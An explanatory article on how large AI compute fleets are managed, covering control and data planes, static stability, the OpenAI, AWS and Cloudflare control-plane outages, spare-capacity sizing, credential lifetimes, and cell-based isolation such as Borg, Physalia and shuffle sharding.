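# Control planes, administrator access and failure containment in large AI compute clusters

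## What manages a large AI compute fleet

A large AI compute fleet is a set of servers, often many thousands, that one operator uses to train and run AI models. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The operator groups nodes into clusters and manages them through a few shared programs, including a scheduler that allocates machines, an identity service that checks who may do what, and a pipeline that installs new software. Each of these programs can act on thousands of nodes, so a fault in one, or a stolen administrator password for it, can do harm on the same scale.

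### Basic terms

Engineers borrowed the terms "control plane" and "data plane" from network routers. A router's control plane creates and distributes the rules that its data plane follows to move packets. AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, extends the split to cloud services in general. Launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, but the running server is part of the data plane. In an AI fleet, the control plane starts jobs, assigns machines, sets configuration and grants access, while the data plane performs training steps and generates replies to users. AWS expects control planes to fail more often because they combine workflows, business logic and databases, while data planes have few moving parts. This argument is plausible, though it is based on complexity rather than failure counts.

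Two more terms describe how far harm spreads. A failure domain is a set of components that one fault can take down together, such as the servers in a rack that share a power feed. Blast radius is the share of a fleet, its workloads or its data that one fault, change or credential can harm. A fault in a small failure domain can have a large blast radius. For example, a power fault in a rack that holds one percent of a cluster's nodes may stop all of the cluster's work if a single job spans every rack. A password that works on every node has a blast radius of the whole cluster, even if no two nodes share any hardware.

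### How large the fleets are

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, illustrates the size of current clusters. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several buildings and linked so tightly that they work as one machine, with about a million planned. An outside estimate, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), put the site's computing power in October 2026 at the equivalent of 536,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 471 megawatts of power for the computing equipment.

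Other sites are larger. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* counted 550,000 GPUs already operating at the company's Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Many workloads can share a campus, so the tools that manage it may reach much more of it than any single job does.

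### The management layers, from the bottom up

The lowest layer is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board that works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to power the server down, reinstall its operating system or open its console. Each BMC controls only one server, but operators manage BMCs in bulk, usually over a separate management network. A tool that holds the credentials for all of them can switch off a cluster with one short script.

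The host operating system and the node agents run above the BMC. Node agents are small programs on each server that start or stop work there on commands from a central system. Large clusters seldom install operating systems by hand. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a typical case, a university research machine in Germany. Administrators build an operating system image once, in a cluster management program called Confluent, and the nodes boot from it, so a mistake in the image reaches all of those nodes.

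Configuration tools do something similar for settings. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020) recommends keeping a supercomputer's settings in version-controlled text files, as the single source of truth, and using a tool to enforce them fully on every node, including nodes that return after a long absence. This is good practice, but if the central file is wrong, the tool may put the error back after an engineer repairs a node by hand.

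The accelerators in a training cluster constantly exchange data over a dedicated high-speed network called the fabric. Some fabrics have a central manager that computes the routes for every switch. On others, a configuration system writes each switch's settings. *Matryoshka* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta runs about 900 data-centre networks and uses a dedicated system to generate switch configurations because scripts no longer suffice. A wrong route or a faulty switch template can isolate thousands of healthy nodes.

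The cluster scheduler decides which job runs where. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, keeps a queue of jobs and assigns nodes to them. Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing, works from configuration files in which administrators declare what should be running, and it continuously adjusts the cluster to match (*Towards a Definition of the Computational Architecture of Open Scholarly Infrastructures*, 2026). If an administrator declares that nothing should be running, Kubernetes stops everything. Either scheduler can start or kill any job on any node it manages, and the number of nodes depends on the operator. Microsoft's Cosmos data system had more than 45,000 machines in each cluster, according to *KEA* (2021). Meta (2025) describes its cluster manager, Twine, as able to manage millions of machines in one region, although an ordinary Kubernetes or Slurm cluster reaches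 a practical limit far below that.

Storage holds the training data, the finished models and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run's state from which it can restart. Someone with full rights over storage can ruin the work of every accelerator without access to any of them. Storage also links otherwise unrelated jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 63-node GPU cluster where checkpoints travelled over a shared file-system path. The study concluded that faster network links alone would not be enough, because the path also had to handle enough checkpoint traffic in parallel.

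The identity service authenticates people and programs and issues the credentials that the other layers accept. Anyone who controls it can grant themselves rights in every system that relies on it, which in many companies includes office email as well as the fleet. The deployment pipeline has comparable reach because it builds and installs new versions of the software in the other layers, which requires permission to write to nearly everything.

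Monitoring systems collect data from every part of the fleet. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool at Meta that fetches tracing data from all the GPUs in a job every 5 to 20 seconds. When the team injected about 1,500 faults into jobs of a few hundred GPUs, the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Reading data is harmless in itself, but a wrong reading can remove healthy machines if operators connect monitoring to automation that takes suspect servers out of service, as Meta does.

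On a small system, a handful of servers may host most of these layers. Otus runs its scheduler, fabric management, name lookup, monitoring and log collection on three administration servers. If one breaks, software moves its services to the others, but this does not protect against a wrong setting that applies to all three. A frontier operator spreads the same functions over many more machines.

### One job, from submission to running

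Suppose an engineer wants to start a training run on a thousand nodes. When the engineer logs in, the identity service checks the account and issues a credential. The engineer uses that credential to submit the job to the scheduler, which checks permissions and quotas and puts the job in a queue. The job is useless with only some of its nodes, so the scheduler waits until it can allocate all of them together, which is called gang scheduling.

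Before a job starts, many operators test the machines it might use. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how diagnostic tools used in training a Chinese model family look for faulty or slow nodes and pass only healthy ones to the job. The node agents then download the job's software, which the deployment pipeline has placed in a central registry, and connect to storage to load the data and, if the run is resuming, the last checkpoint. The processes on different nodes find one another through a name service and open connections across the fabric. Opening these connections is slow at scale. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.

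Once training begins, the data plane does the work. The job still writes checkpoints to storage and sends measurements to monitoring, but it needs little from the scheduler until something ends it. Even a planned ending needs coordination. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers set up the scheduler on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, to signal a job before terminating it so that the job could shut down cleanly.

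A job that ends unexpectedly has to go through most of this list again. In the simplest form of recovery at Meta, the job returned all its GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requested them again, which could take five minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. A training run of that size may need the central services dozens of times a day.

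### Training and serving

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning all accelerators finish each step together, so one missing node halts the job. Fleets also run other kinds of jobs, and Meta (2024) described a mix that ranged from jobs using one GPU for a couple of minutes to jobs using thousands of servers, which were very sensitive to interruption. If one of the largest jobs fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover, it trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

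To contain failures, Meta divided the run into replicas of several thousand GPUs each. Each replica trains on its own share of the data and periodically exchanges results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the others keep training. In a trial on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The effect on model quality is less certain, because Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

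Prometheus also uses replicas, and it keeps spare hardware idle in case of failures. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, a Russian trade report on the cluster, only 64 of every 72 linked accelerators work at any one time, with eight on standby. Lee and colleagues report an interruption about once every 47,000 GPU-hours during the training of Meta's Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a job using 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. More than 85% of Muse Wonder's pre-training time was still productive.

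Unlike training, serving, the work of answering requests with a finished model, uses many interchangeable copies of the model. The operator loads each copy onto a separate group of accelerators, and a load balancer sends each request to any free group. If one copy in a hundred fails, capacity falls by one percent, and with some headroom users don't notice. But if the whole serving system stops, users get no answers until it recovers, whereas a stopped training run is delayed and loses the work since its last checkpoint.

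Spare accelerators, replicas and extra copies of a model protect against faults in one machine or rack, but they offer little protection against a fault in the control plane. A scheduler that wrongly cancels jobs will cancel all the replicas it manages, and an identity service that rejects valid credentials will reject them for every copy that depends on it.

### Why operators centralise anyway

The most obvious reason to manage a fleet with central tools is that a team cannot handle 80 failures a day, the count for a single large job, by logging in to servers. Central tools also keep nodes consistent, which matters particularly in synchronous training, where one node with an old driver can slow all the others. They make repair quick as well, and operators use them to distribute security patches. After the Muse Wonder runs, Meta made changes across its fleet, including firmware fixes, and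 Lee and colleagues report that the average interval between interruptions rose from 47,000 GPU-hours to more than 54,000.

A single scheduler for the whole pool can also reduce the cost of idle accelerators by giving free machines to whichever teams need them. *Container-based Cluster Orchestration Systems* (2018) links better use of resources to lower operating costs, and Microsoft reported average processor use above 60% for Cosmos, which it called industry-leading. In *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, Tang (2025) prefers central controllers inside a data centre because they are simpler and make better decisions, and often recommends pairing a central control plane with a decentralised data plane.

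These are strong reasons, and few operators could give up the benefits. But each benefit depends on a single action reaching many machines, and a mistake reaches just as many. An engineer who types a bad setting into servers by hand will probably notice at the second or third. If the same engineer commits that setting to the central configuration, the tool may apply it to 10,000 nodes before anyone has looked at one. *KEA* calls cluster-wide settings very impactful and describes Cosmos operators who move cautiously and validate for long periods, which makes progress very slow.

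### Three kinds of harm

A failure in the management layers can do three kinds of damage. The most visible is loss of service, in which jobs stop or users get errors. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) covers an analysis of outage reports from US users, which found that days of major disruption on leading AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The analysis defines a major disruption as more than ten times a service's normal daily reports. User reports cannot show how many of those days began in a control plane, although the analysis lists orchestration and authentication among the possible causes.

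Losing the ability to administer the fleet is harder to notice. Running jobs may continue and users may see nothing wrong, but the operator can no longer start a job, replace a failed node, change a setting or log in. Engineers may discover this only when another fault occurs and they cannot fix it.

The remaining harm is destruction or theft by someone who holds administrator rights, whether an insider or an intruder with a stolen account. The scheduler cancels jobs, the storage system deletes checkpoints or copies out a model's weights, and the BMCs wipe servers, all in response to valid commands. Spare capacity restores service after a hardware fault, and a separate route into the machines restores control when the login system fails. Neither stops someone whose credentials also work on the spare machines and the backups.

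## When running workloads depend on the control plane

A control plane can, in principle, fail for hours without users noticing. An accelerator that already holds a model in memory can answer requests without a scheduler, and a training job that has all its nodes can continue. In practice, running workloads often still depend on the control plane. During outages at OpenAI in 2024 and AWS in 2025, healthy machines dropped out of service because they needed things only the control plane could supply, such as a network address or a fresh credential.

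### Static stability

A system is statically stable if it keeps working, without being changed, while something it depends on is down. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* illustrates this with EC2, which rents out virtual servers called instances. To launch an instance, the control plane has to find a physical server with room, attach a network connection and a disk, generate credentials, install firewall rules, record the results in several databases and send the new configuration to the systems that need it. A running instance needs very little of this. Each physical server keeps its own copy of the routing information for its instances, so if the control plane fails, the server misses updates but existing traffic continues. According to the paper, an instance can even reboot without the control plane.

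A control plane fails more often than a data plane because it is more complex, as the length of that list shows. Suppose a launch needs seven systems, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. Launches will then work about 99.3% of the time and fail for around five hours a month, compared with 43 minutes if they needed only one system. Demand on a control plane is also uneven, light on most days but very heavy after a large failure, when everyone tries to replace lost machines at once.

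For this reason AWS advises customers not to rely on launching new machines in an emergency. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a service that needs six instances to carry its traffic and runs across three availability zones, which are physically separate sites in one region. If the service runs two instances in each zone, losing a zone leaves four, and the operator must launch two more through a control plane that may also be failing. Running three in each zone, or nine in all, leaves six after the loss of a zone, so the operator doesn't need to launch any, but this takes 50% more instances than the traffic requires. The extra falls to 33% with four zones and 20% with six, because more zones remain to share the lost zone's load.

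### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements, on all of its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters within half an hour. This took down every product the company offered, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

A mistake in the new service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's API servers, the programs through which people and software read or change the state of a Kubernetes cluster. Each request took more work to process in larger clusters. Thousands of nodes sent these requests at the same time, which overloaded the API servers in most of the large clusters and took down their control planes.

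OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Users noticed nothing at first because each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers, which hid the fault while the installation continued. Over the next 20 minutes these answers expired, and services began to fail because they could not get new ones. The extra lookups put even more load on the control plane.

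Engineers received an alert at 3:13 pm Pacific time and knew the cause by 3:16, when the first customers felt the effects. They only had to remove the telemetry service, but the command had to go through the API servers, which were too busy to respond. The engineers tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interfaces, and adding API server capacity, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. Some clusters stayed degraded even after engineers regained control, because so many services tried to download what they needed at once.

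According to an engineer's post on ahmet.im, a Kubernetes feature that ranks incoming requests might have shortened the lockout by letting an administrator's command go ahead of requests from monitoring agents. It is unknown whether OpenAI had the feature switched on.

The cause of the DNS failure is also in some doubt. OpenAI says DNS lookups require the API server. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, disagrees, drawing on experience at the hosting company Render. A standard Kubernetes DNS server needs the API server only when it starts up, then answers from a copy of the DNS records in memory. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the same machines as the control plane, which is a common default. If overload or the attempted repair forced those machines to restart, the DNS servers could not have come back.

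Render had made this mistake itself by running DNS servers on its control plane machines. In January 2022 one of its control planes became overloaded and engineers rebooted the machines. The DNS servers could not start again, so requests to healthy services failed. Render then moved DNS to the nodes that run customers' work, which took a few lines of configuration. In May 2024 a telemetry service overwhelmed several of its control planes at once, much as one did at OpenAI, but customers' running services continued. This is one company's account of its own incidents, but it is unusually close to a before-and-after test.

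### Why the test cluster stayed healthy

OpenAI had tested the telemetry service on a smaller staging cluster and saw no problem, because the load grows with the size of the cluster. Telemetry software usually runs one copy on every node, and each copy may begin by requesting a list of the programs on its own node. Kubernetes does not index these records by node, so, as Mauskop explains, the database reads the records for the entire cluster to answer each request and then discards nearly all of them.

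In a cluster of *n* nodes with *k* programs on each, one request reads *kn* records. All *n* nodes send the request, so together they read *kn*² records, and ten times as many nodes create 100 times the load. With 20 programs per node, the total is 20 million records for 1,000 nodes and 2 billion for 10,000 nodes.

| Nodes | Records read per request | Records read when every node asks once |
|---|---|---|
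| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5 million |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 500 million |

If the telemetry service's requests took up 1% of the API servers' capacity on a 50-node staging cluster, they would cause little concern. But the load grows with the square of the number of nodes, so with the same servers, a 500-node cluster would use all of the capacity and a 5,000-node cluster would need 100 times as much. Before the rollout, OpenAI checked how much processor time and memory the service would use in every cluster, but it did not check the load on the API servers.

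The same arithmetic makes shrinking a cluster an effective emergency measure. Removing half the nodes cuts the load by three quarters, whereas doubling the number of API servers at best halves the load on each. The arithmetic also matters when choosing a cluster's size. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a study of how fast Kubernetes can start programs, attributes the usual limit of 5,000 nodes per cluster to load on the API server.

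Simulating most of the nodes makes it possible to test at full scale cheaply. The *KUBEDIRECT* experiments did this with simulated node software. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that runs a training job's control logic on ordinary processors, without GPUs. At a simulated scale of 100,000 GPUs, the parts of the job took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, which would have been a serious delay in a 20-second training step. The team reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready, and later measured the same delay on the real machines. The tool also tested the outside services that the job relies on, including the scheduler and telemetry. It would not catch faults in code that runs on the GPU, but those do not include an overloaded API server.

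### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, disappeared from DNS in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to a timing fault in the automation that maintains the address records. One program draws up lists of load balancers, and three identical programs in different zones apply them. One of the three was running unusually late and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another, which was cleaning up out-of-date lists, then deleted the old list and left the record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers did it by hand and had DNS fully restored at 2:25 am. AWS later switched off the automation worldwide.

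Existing EC2 instances stayed healthy throughout, as static stability promises. New launches failed, and they went on failing long after DNS had recovered.

EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical server, a time-limited record that it must renew every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the fleet expired, and EC2 does not place new instances on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system was working at full capacity but making no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established recovery procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the management hosts a few at a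 time, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and clients that send 5. A client gives up on a request after 5 seconds and retries up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server never recovers. A full queue takes 15 seconds to work through, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has abandoned it and sent another. Retries can turn 5 new requests a second into as many as 30, three times what the server can handle. If the queue can hold only 35 requests, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time and the system recovers, though the shorter queue turns away more requests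 during the surge.

Isaacs and colleagues cite OpenAI's outage as an example of the same type of failure, but that is debatable. By their definition, the system stays broken after the cause has gone. OpenAI's telemetry service kept sending requests until engineers removed it, and recovery then began immediately. The AWS event fits the definition much better.

Once the leases were back, a second backlog formed in the system that sends network settings to new instances. Some instances started but could not connect to anything. Launches returned to normal at 10:36 am, and at 1:50 pm AWS finished removing the limits it had imposed. The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, and launch trouble continued for almost eleven and a half hours afterward.

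Some customers also lost running capacity in services that run on EC2. AWS's load balancers test the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that fail. During the recovery, new machines failed these tests because their network settings had not yet arrived, and results alternated between pass and fail. The load balancers took working capacity out of service until engineers disabled the automatic response. In Redshift, a data warehouse service, the credentials of some nodes expired while the control plane was unable to renew them. Automation then tried to replace those nodes, which required new EC2 instances. Some customers' data warehouses remained unavailable until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than a day after DNS came back, though the instances they ran on may have been healthy.

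### Cloudflare, November 2023

A control plane can have hidden dependencies of its own. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, ran its control plane across three data centres in Oregon so that it could survive the failure of any one. On 2 November 2023 the largest lost power. Prince (2023) reports in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that two systems for processing logs and analytics ran only in that building, and that services in the supposedly redundant cluster needed them. Cloudflare had tested losing each of the other two data centres, and the redundant part of this one, but never the whole building.

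Cloudflare's customers' traffic kept flowing, so the data plane was statically stable, but customers could not reliably change their settings for about six hours. When Cloudflare moved services to a backup site in Europe, retried requests overwhelmed those services, and engineers had to limit the request rate. AWS engineers had to do the same two years later.

### What AI workloads need

The EC2 pattern, in which existing work continues and only new work stops when the control plane fails, fits some AI workloads better than others. Training jobs and model servers need different things from the control plane. Both need far more from it when they restart than while they are running.

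| | Training job | Model server |
|---|---|---|
| Each minute | Nothing from the scheduler; valid credentials for storage | Nothing from the scheduler; addresses and credentials that still work |
| At restart | All its nodes together, their addresses, software and the last checkpoint | One group of accelerators, software, model weights and a place in the load balancer |
| After a node loss | A replacement, unless it can continue with fewer nodes | Nothing immediately; capacity falls slightly |

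The entries for a running job depend on how the operator has built the job. In a plain synchronous job, the GPUs exchange results directly over the fabric. Meta's replica design, which lets most of a job continue when one part fails, adds a dependency on a consensus service, a small shared database that records which replicas are healthy. Each replica reports to this service at the start of every step, or about three times a minute with steps of about 20 seconds. If the service stopped, the replicas would presumably have no way to agree on which of them should continue. The design makes the job less dependent on the scheduler and more dependent on a smaller service, which is probably an improvement, provided the service does not run on the cluster's control plane.

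Running workloads also have a less obvious need to renew their credentials. An example in the Kubernetes documentation uses an access token that lasts 3,607 seconds, about an hour. Software on the node normally renews such tokens through the API server. AWS warns that workloads on its on-premises Outposts hardware that use temporary credentials from its regional identity service cannot get new ones while disconnected, and that the old ones expire. A training job in this position might keep computing for hours without being able to save a checkpoint. It would look healthy on most dashboards, but the next hardware failure would destroy all the work since the last successful save.

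By default, Kubernetes marks a node as unreachable after 40 seconds without contact and begins to evict the programs on it five minutes later. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* reports that the cut-off node cannot receive the eviction order, so its programs keep running until the connection returns, and then they stop. A six-minute network fault between the control plane and a few nodes could therefore kill a synchronous training job when the fault is repaired, even if the network between the GPUs never failed. AWS tested ordinary services with default settings, and the software that manages training jobs may behave differently. Operators can also lengthen the five-minute wait.

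Kubernetes limits evictions during larger faults. If every node appears to be unreachable, it evicts nothing, on the assumption that the problem is in its own connection. If 55% or more of the nodes in a zone are unhealthy, it evicts more slowly, by default one node every 100 seconds in clusters of more than 50 nodes (Kubernetes' *Nodes*). The slower rate suits a website with hundreds of interchangeable copies, but for a synchronous job one eviction is as bad as a hundred. AWS's managed version of Kubernetes stops evictions in this situation for all but the largest clusters, which is better for training.

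### Restarts and lost nodes

*MoFa* (2025), which presents a model for predicting training performance, sorts recovery into three levels. At the mildest level, the job restarts its processes on the nodes it already has, which may not require the scheduler. At the next level, the scheduler replaces only the faulty part. At the most severe level, the scheduler reallocates every node, which requires the entire control plane to be working.

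Many ordinary set-ups depend heavily on the control plane. A sample training script from the cloud company Crusoe requests two nodes from the Slurm scheduler, uses the first as the meeting point, and returns the job to the head of the queue if a node fails. This is convenient when the scheduler is healthy, but if it is down, a job that has lost a node has to wait until the scheduler is back.

Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures arrive at random, a run of that size would have about a one in four chance of getting through an outage as long as OpenAI's (four hours and 22 minutes) without needing to restart. At 100,000 GPUs, with one failure every 18 minutes, it would have almost no chance. Clusters of this size lose the benefit of static stability within minutes unless they can recover from a failed node by themselves.

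Control planes may also depend on each other. On clusters with more than 8,000 GPUs, NVIDIA runs the Slurm controller inside Kubernetes and relies on Kubernetes, rather than Slurm's own backup mechanism, to recreate it after a failure. This removes a complicated piece of software but makes Slurm's recovery partly dependent on the Kubernetes control plane. While that control plane is down, software on the controller's node can still restart the controller if it crashes, but if the node fails, the controller can't be recreated elsewhere until the control plane returns.

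Model servers are less affected, since losing one copy barely matters in a large fleet. Rebooting machines is a bigger problem, because it is a natural response to a strange fault but can leave working servers idle during a control-plane outage. When a Kubernetes node starts, it gets the list of programs to run from the API server. If the API server doesn't reply, the node starts only the few programs that an administrator has defined on the node itself. In this respect Kubernetes is less statically stable than EC2. Engineers also cannot start the missing programs by hand with the usual local tools. AWS's *Application network traffic through network disconnections* notes that with some networking software, a reboot during an outage also wipes the routes the node had been using.

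### The cost of spare accelerators

AWS's sizing rule looks impractical for AI. Running nine instances to do the work of six would leave a third of an operator's accelerators idle in normal times. Few operators would accept that, and many could not buy enough accelerators to do it. The rule also makes little sense for a single large training run. If a run spans several buildings and loses one, it will stop or shrink, and the damage is mostly delay.

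But the 50% protects against the loss of an entire zone. Surviving a control-plane outage takes much less spare capacity because the machines still work. The operator needs only enough spare nodes to cover the ordinary failures that occur before the control plane recovers.

A 100,000-GPU job with a failure every 18 minutes would have an average of 47 failures during a 14-hour outage, which is about as long as EC2's launch trouble lasted from start to finish. If each failure permanently disabled an eight-GPU server, the job would need 47 spare servers, or 376 GPUs, about 0.4% of its total. A pool of 70 spare servers, a little under 0.6%, would leave a comfortable margin for more failures than average. This assumes that failures are independent, which they sometimes aren't. Salpekar and colleagues report a firmware bug that caused a growing number of storage drive failures, and a bad batch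 of parts could empty the pool much faster.

The job must also be able to use the spares without going through the scheduler, so the operator has to assign them in advance. Meta does something similar to save time, reserving a few GPUs as standbys to avoid much of the wait for a new allocation. When a node fails, the system described in *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps a reserved spare into the live job and repairs the connections around it, with no new allocation. In tests with induced failures, training resumed after about 40 seconds.

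A job can also restart on the surviving hardware. *Leto* (2026) studies in-place recovery, in which a replacement process starts on the same node and loads its state from a neighbour's memory. This needs no spare machines, but it cannot help if the node is dead. Both projects aim at faster recovery, and independence from the scheduler is a side effect. At the failure rate *Leto* projects for large jobs, a recovery time of 88 seconds would consume about 10.6% of the run, so operators have a reason to adopt this protection even if they never think about control-plane outages.

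For model servers, the same failure rate over 14 hours would remove less than half a percent of capacity, so they do not need a special pool. Changes in demand are harder to handle. An operator that lends accelerators to other work overnight needs the scheduler to get them back in the morning, and an outage then would leave it short of capacity. The operator can lend less, or it can let users wait longer or use a smaller model during a shortage, if that mechanism works without the control plane.

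Caching addresses takes even fewer resources. OpenAI's caches worked for up to 20 minutes, then discarded correct addresses because they were old. The engineer at ahmet.im asks why the DNS servers didn't keep giving out the last known addresses. Few programs move while a control plane is down, so old addresses are mostly right. They become dangerous if programs do move and the records don't change to match, for example when an update has just begun. The cache should therefore raise an alarm whenever it can't refresh, since OpenAI's caches also hid the fault while it spread. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* recommends similar preparation, some of it free, such as storing a copy of any control-plane data that a recovery plan needs, and creating storage areas and user accounts in advance.

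Longer-lasting credentials keep working through longer outages, but a thief can also use them for longer. A one-hour token would have expired during all three outages if nothing could renew it, while a one-day token would have lasted through them. A sensible compromise might be to give machines long-lived credentials that give access only to the storage their job needs, and to keep people's credentials short-lived. On AWS's Outposts clusters, administrators can fall back on locally stored certificates to sign in when the central identity service is unreachable. Long lifetimes also speed recovery after an outage. A machine connected to AWS from a customer's own building may take up to 30 minutes to renew expired credentials after the network returns, and it cannot rejoin its cluster until then (AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections*).

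Operators can't rely on any of these measures until they have tested it. After its outage, OpenAI said it would test whether the data plane can keep running without the control plane, and Cloudflare said it would test the removal of entire data centres. A useful test for an AI cluster would cut off the scheduler, identity service and DNS for longer than the longest-lived credential lasts, and would include a node failure and a reboot during that time. A five-minute test at OpenAI would probably have found nothing, because cached addresses lasted up to 20 minutes.

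## Splitting a fleet into cells

Static stability protects running work when a control plane stops, but it does little when a working control plane carries out a bad instruction, because the instruction still reaches every machine that control plane manages. Operators can limit both kinds of harm by splitting the fleet into cells. Each cell is a self-contained copy of the system, with its own control plane, and serves only its part of the fleet. If an operator runs 20,000 nodes as ten cells of 2,000, an overloaded API server or a mistaken deletion in one cell affects a tenth of the machines, provided the cells are actually independent.

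### What counts as a cell

Engineers also divide systems into replicas, namespaces and regions, but these often share a control plane. A replica is an extra copy of a program or data within one system, and the same scheduler usually manages all the copies. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster that administrators use to give each team its own quotas and permissions. Every namespace in a cluster depends on the same API servers, so an overload like OpenAI's in December 2024 affects all of them.

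A region is a geographical area where a cloud company has data centres, and it can hold many cells. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024), every region has several cells of Kinesis, a data-streaming service, for customers and several more for AWS's own services.

| Division | What it separates | What the parts usually still share |
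|---|---|---|
| Replica | Individual machines or processes | Scheduler, configuration, credentials |
| Namespace | Teams' quotas and permissions | API servers, database, node software |
| Region | Buildings, power, local networks | Software versions, often the identity service |
| Cell | Control planes and the work they manage | Software versions, administrators, the component that sends work to each cell |

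All the cells share the component that sends each request or job to the right cell. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complex mapping only moves the problem to the mapping service, and that calls between cells make the cells depend on one another again. A fixed rule, such as assigning customers by account number, is easy to keep running. A service that checks every cell's free capacity before placing each job makes better use of the machines, but it comes close to being the single scheduler the operator wanted to avoid.

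### Borg and Physalia

Borg, Google's internal cluster manager, is an early and influential example. In a 2015 paper, Google's engineers defined a cell as a set of machines that Borg manages as a unit, and put the median size at about 10,000 machines. Each cell had its own central controller, which ran as five copies. The engineers kept the cells independent so that operators' errors and spreading failures would stay within one cell. They gave this, rather than any limit on how far Borg could scale, as their main reason for not building larger cells.

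When Google simulated splitting one cell's workload among several smaller cells, the smaller cells needed significantly more machines in total, because scattered free space is harder to fill. Google built its cells fairly large, partly to save machines and partly to have room for large computations.

Amazon went much further in the other direction after an outage on 21 April 2011. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how a badly executed network change made 13% of the virtual disks in one availability zone unavailable. The disks belong to EBS, a service that keeps two copies of each disk. When a copy is lost, the servers have to agree with a central authority on which copy is now the main one. In 2011 that authority was the EBS control plane, which used the same database to handle customers' requests. As more disks failed, negotiations over main copies and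 retries piled up and slowed the control plane, and customers across the whole region had trouble managing their disks.

Amazon's replacement, Physalia, gives each virtual disk its own tiny database, a cell of seven nodes. A cell can accept a change as long as four of its nodes agree. Cells never coordinate with each other. The system tries to give every server a different mix of nodes from many cells, so that a malformed update that crashes all seven nodes of one cell should destroy only that cell.

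Seven nodes per cell was a compromise, because larger cells are more likely to keep a majority when faults are scattered but less likely to when most nodes fail at once. If each node is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a three-node cell loses its majority about 3 times in 10,000, and a seven-node cell about 3 times in 10 million. But if a disaster disables 60% of all nodes at random, about 35% of three-node cells keep a majority, compared with 29% of seven-node cells. Brooker and colleagues also found that larger cells become less likely to keep a majority than smaller ones once more than 50% of nodes fail.

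Physalia's cells depend on one control plane per installation to create and repair them. Brooker and colleagues considered letting the cells manage their own repairs, but decided that this would add communication and dependencies between them. The shared control plane works because a cell needs it only when nodes fail or its disk's users move, and a cell can keep running after losing three nodes.

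### Shuffle sharding

Physalia gives every server a different mix of cells, and the same method works for customers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains how the company developed it for Route 53, its DNS service, which attackers regularly flood with traffic.

Suppose eight workers serve all customers, and one customer sends a request that crashes any worker that handles it. If any worker can take any request, retries carry the bad one from worker to worker until all eight are down. If the operator divides the workers into four fixed pairs, the customer can crash only its own pair, but a quarter of all customers use that pair. Shuffle sharding assigns each customer to any two of the eight workers. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, so if customers are spread evenly, only 1 in 28, or 3.6%, are assigned the same two workers as the customer sending the bad request.

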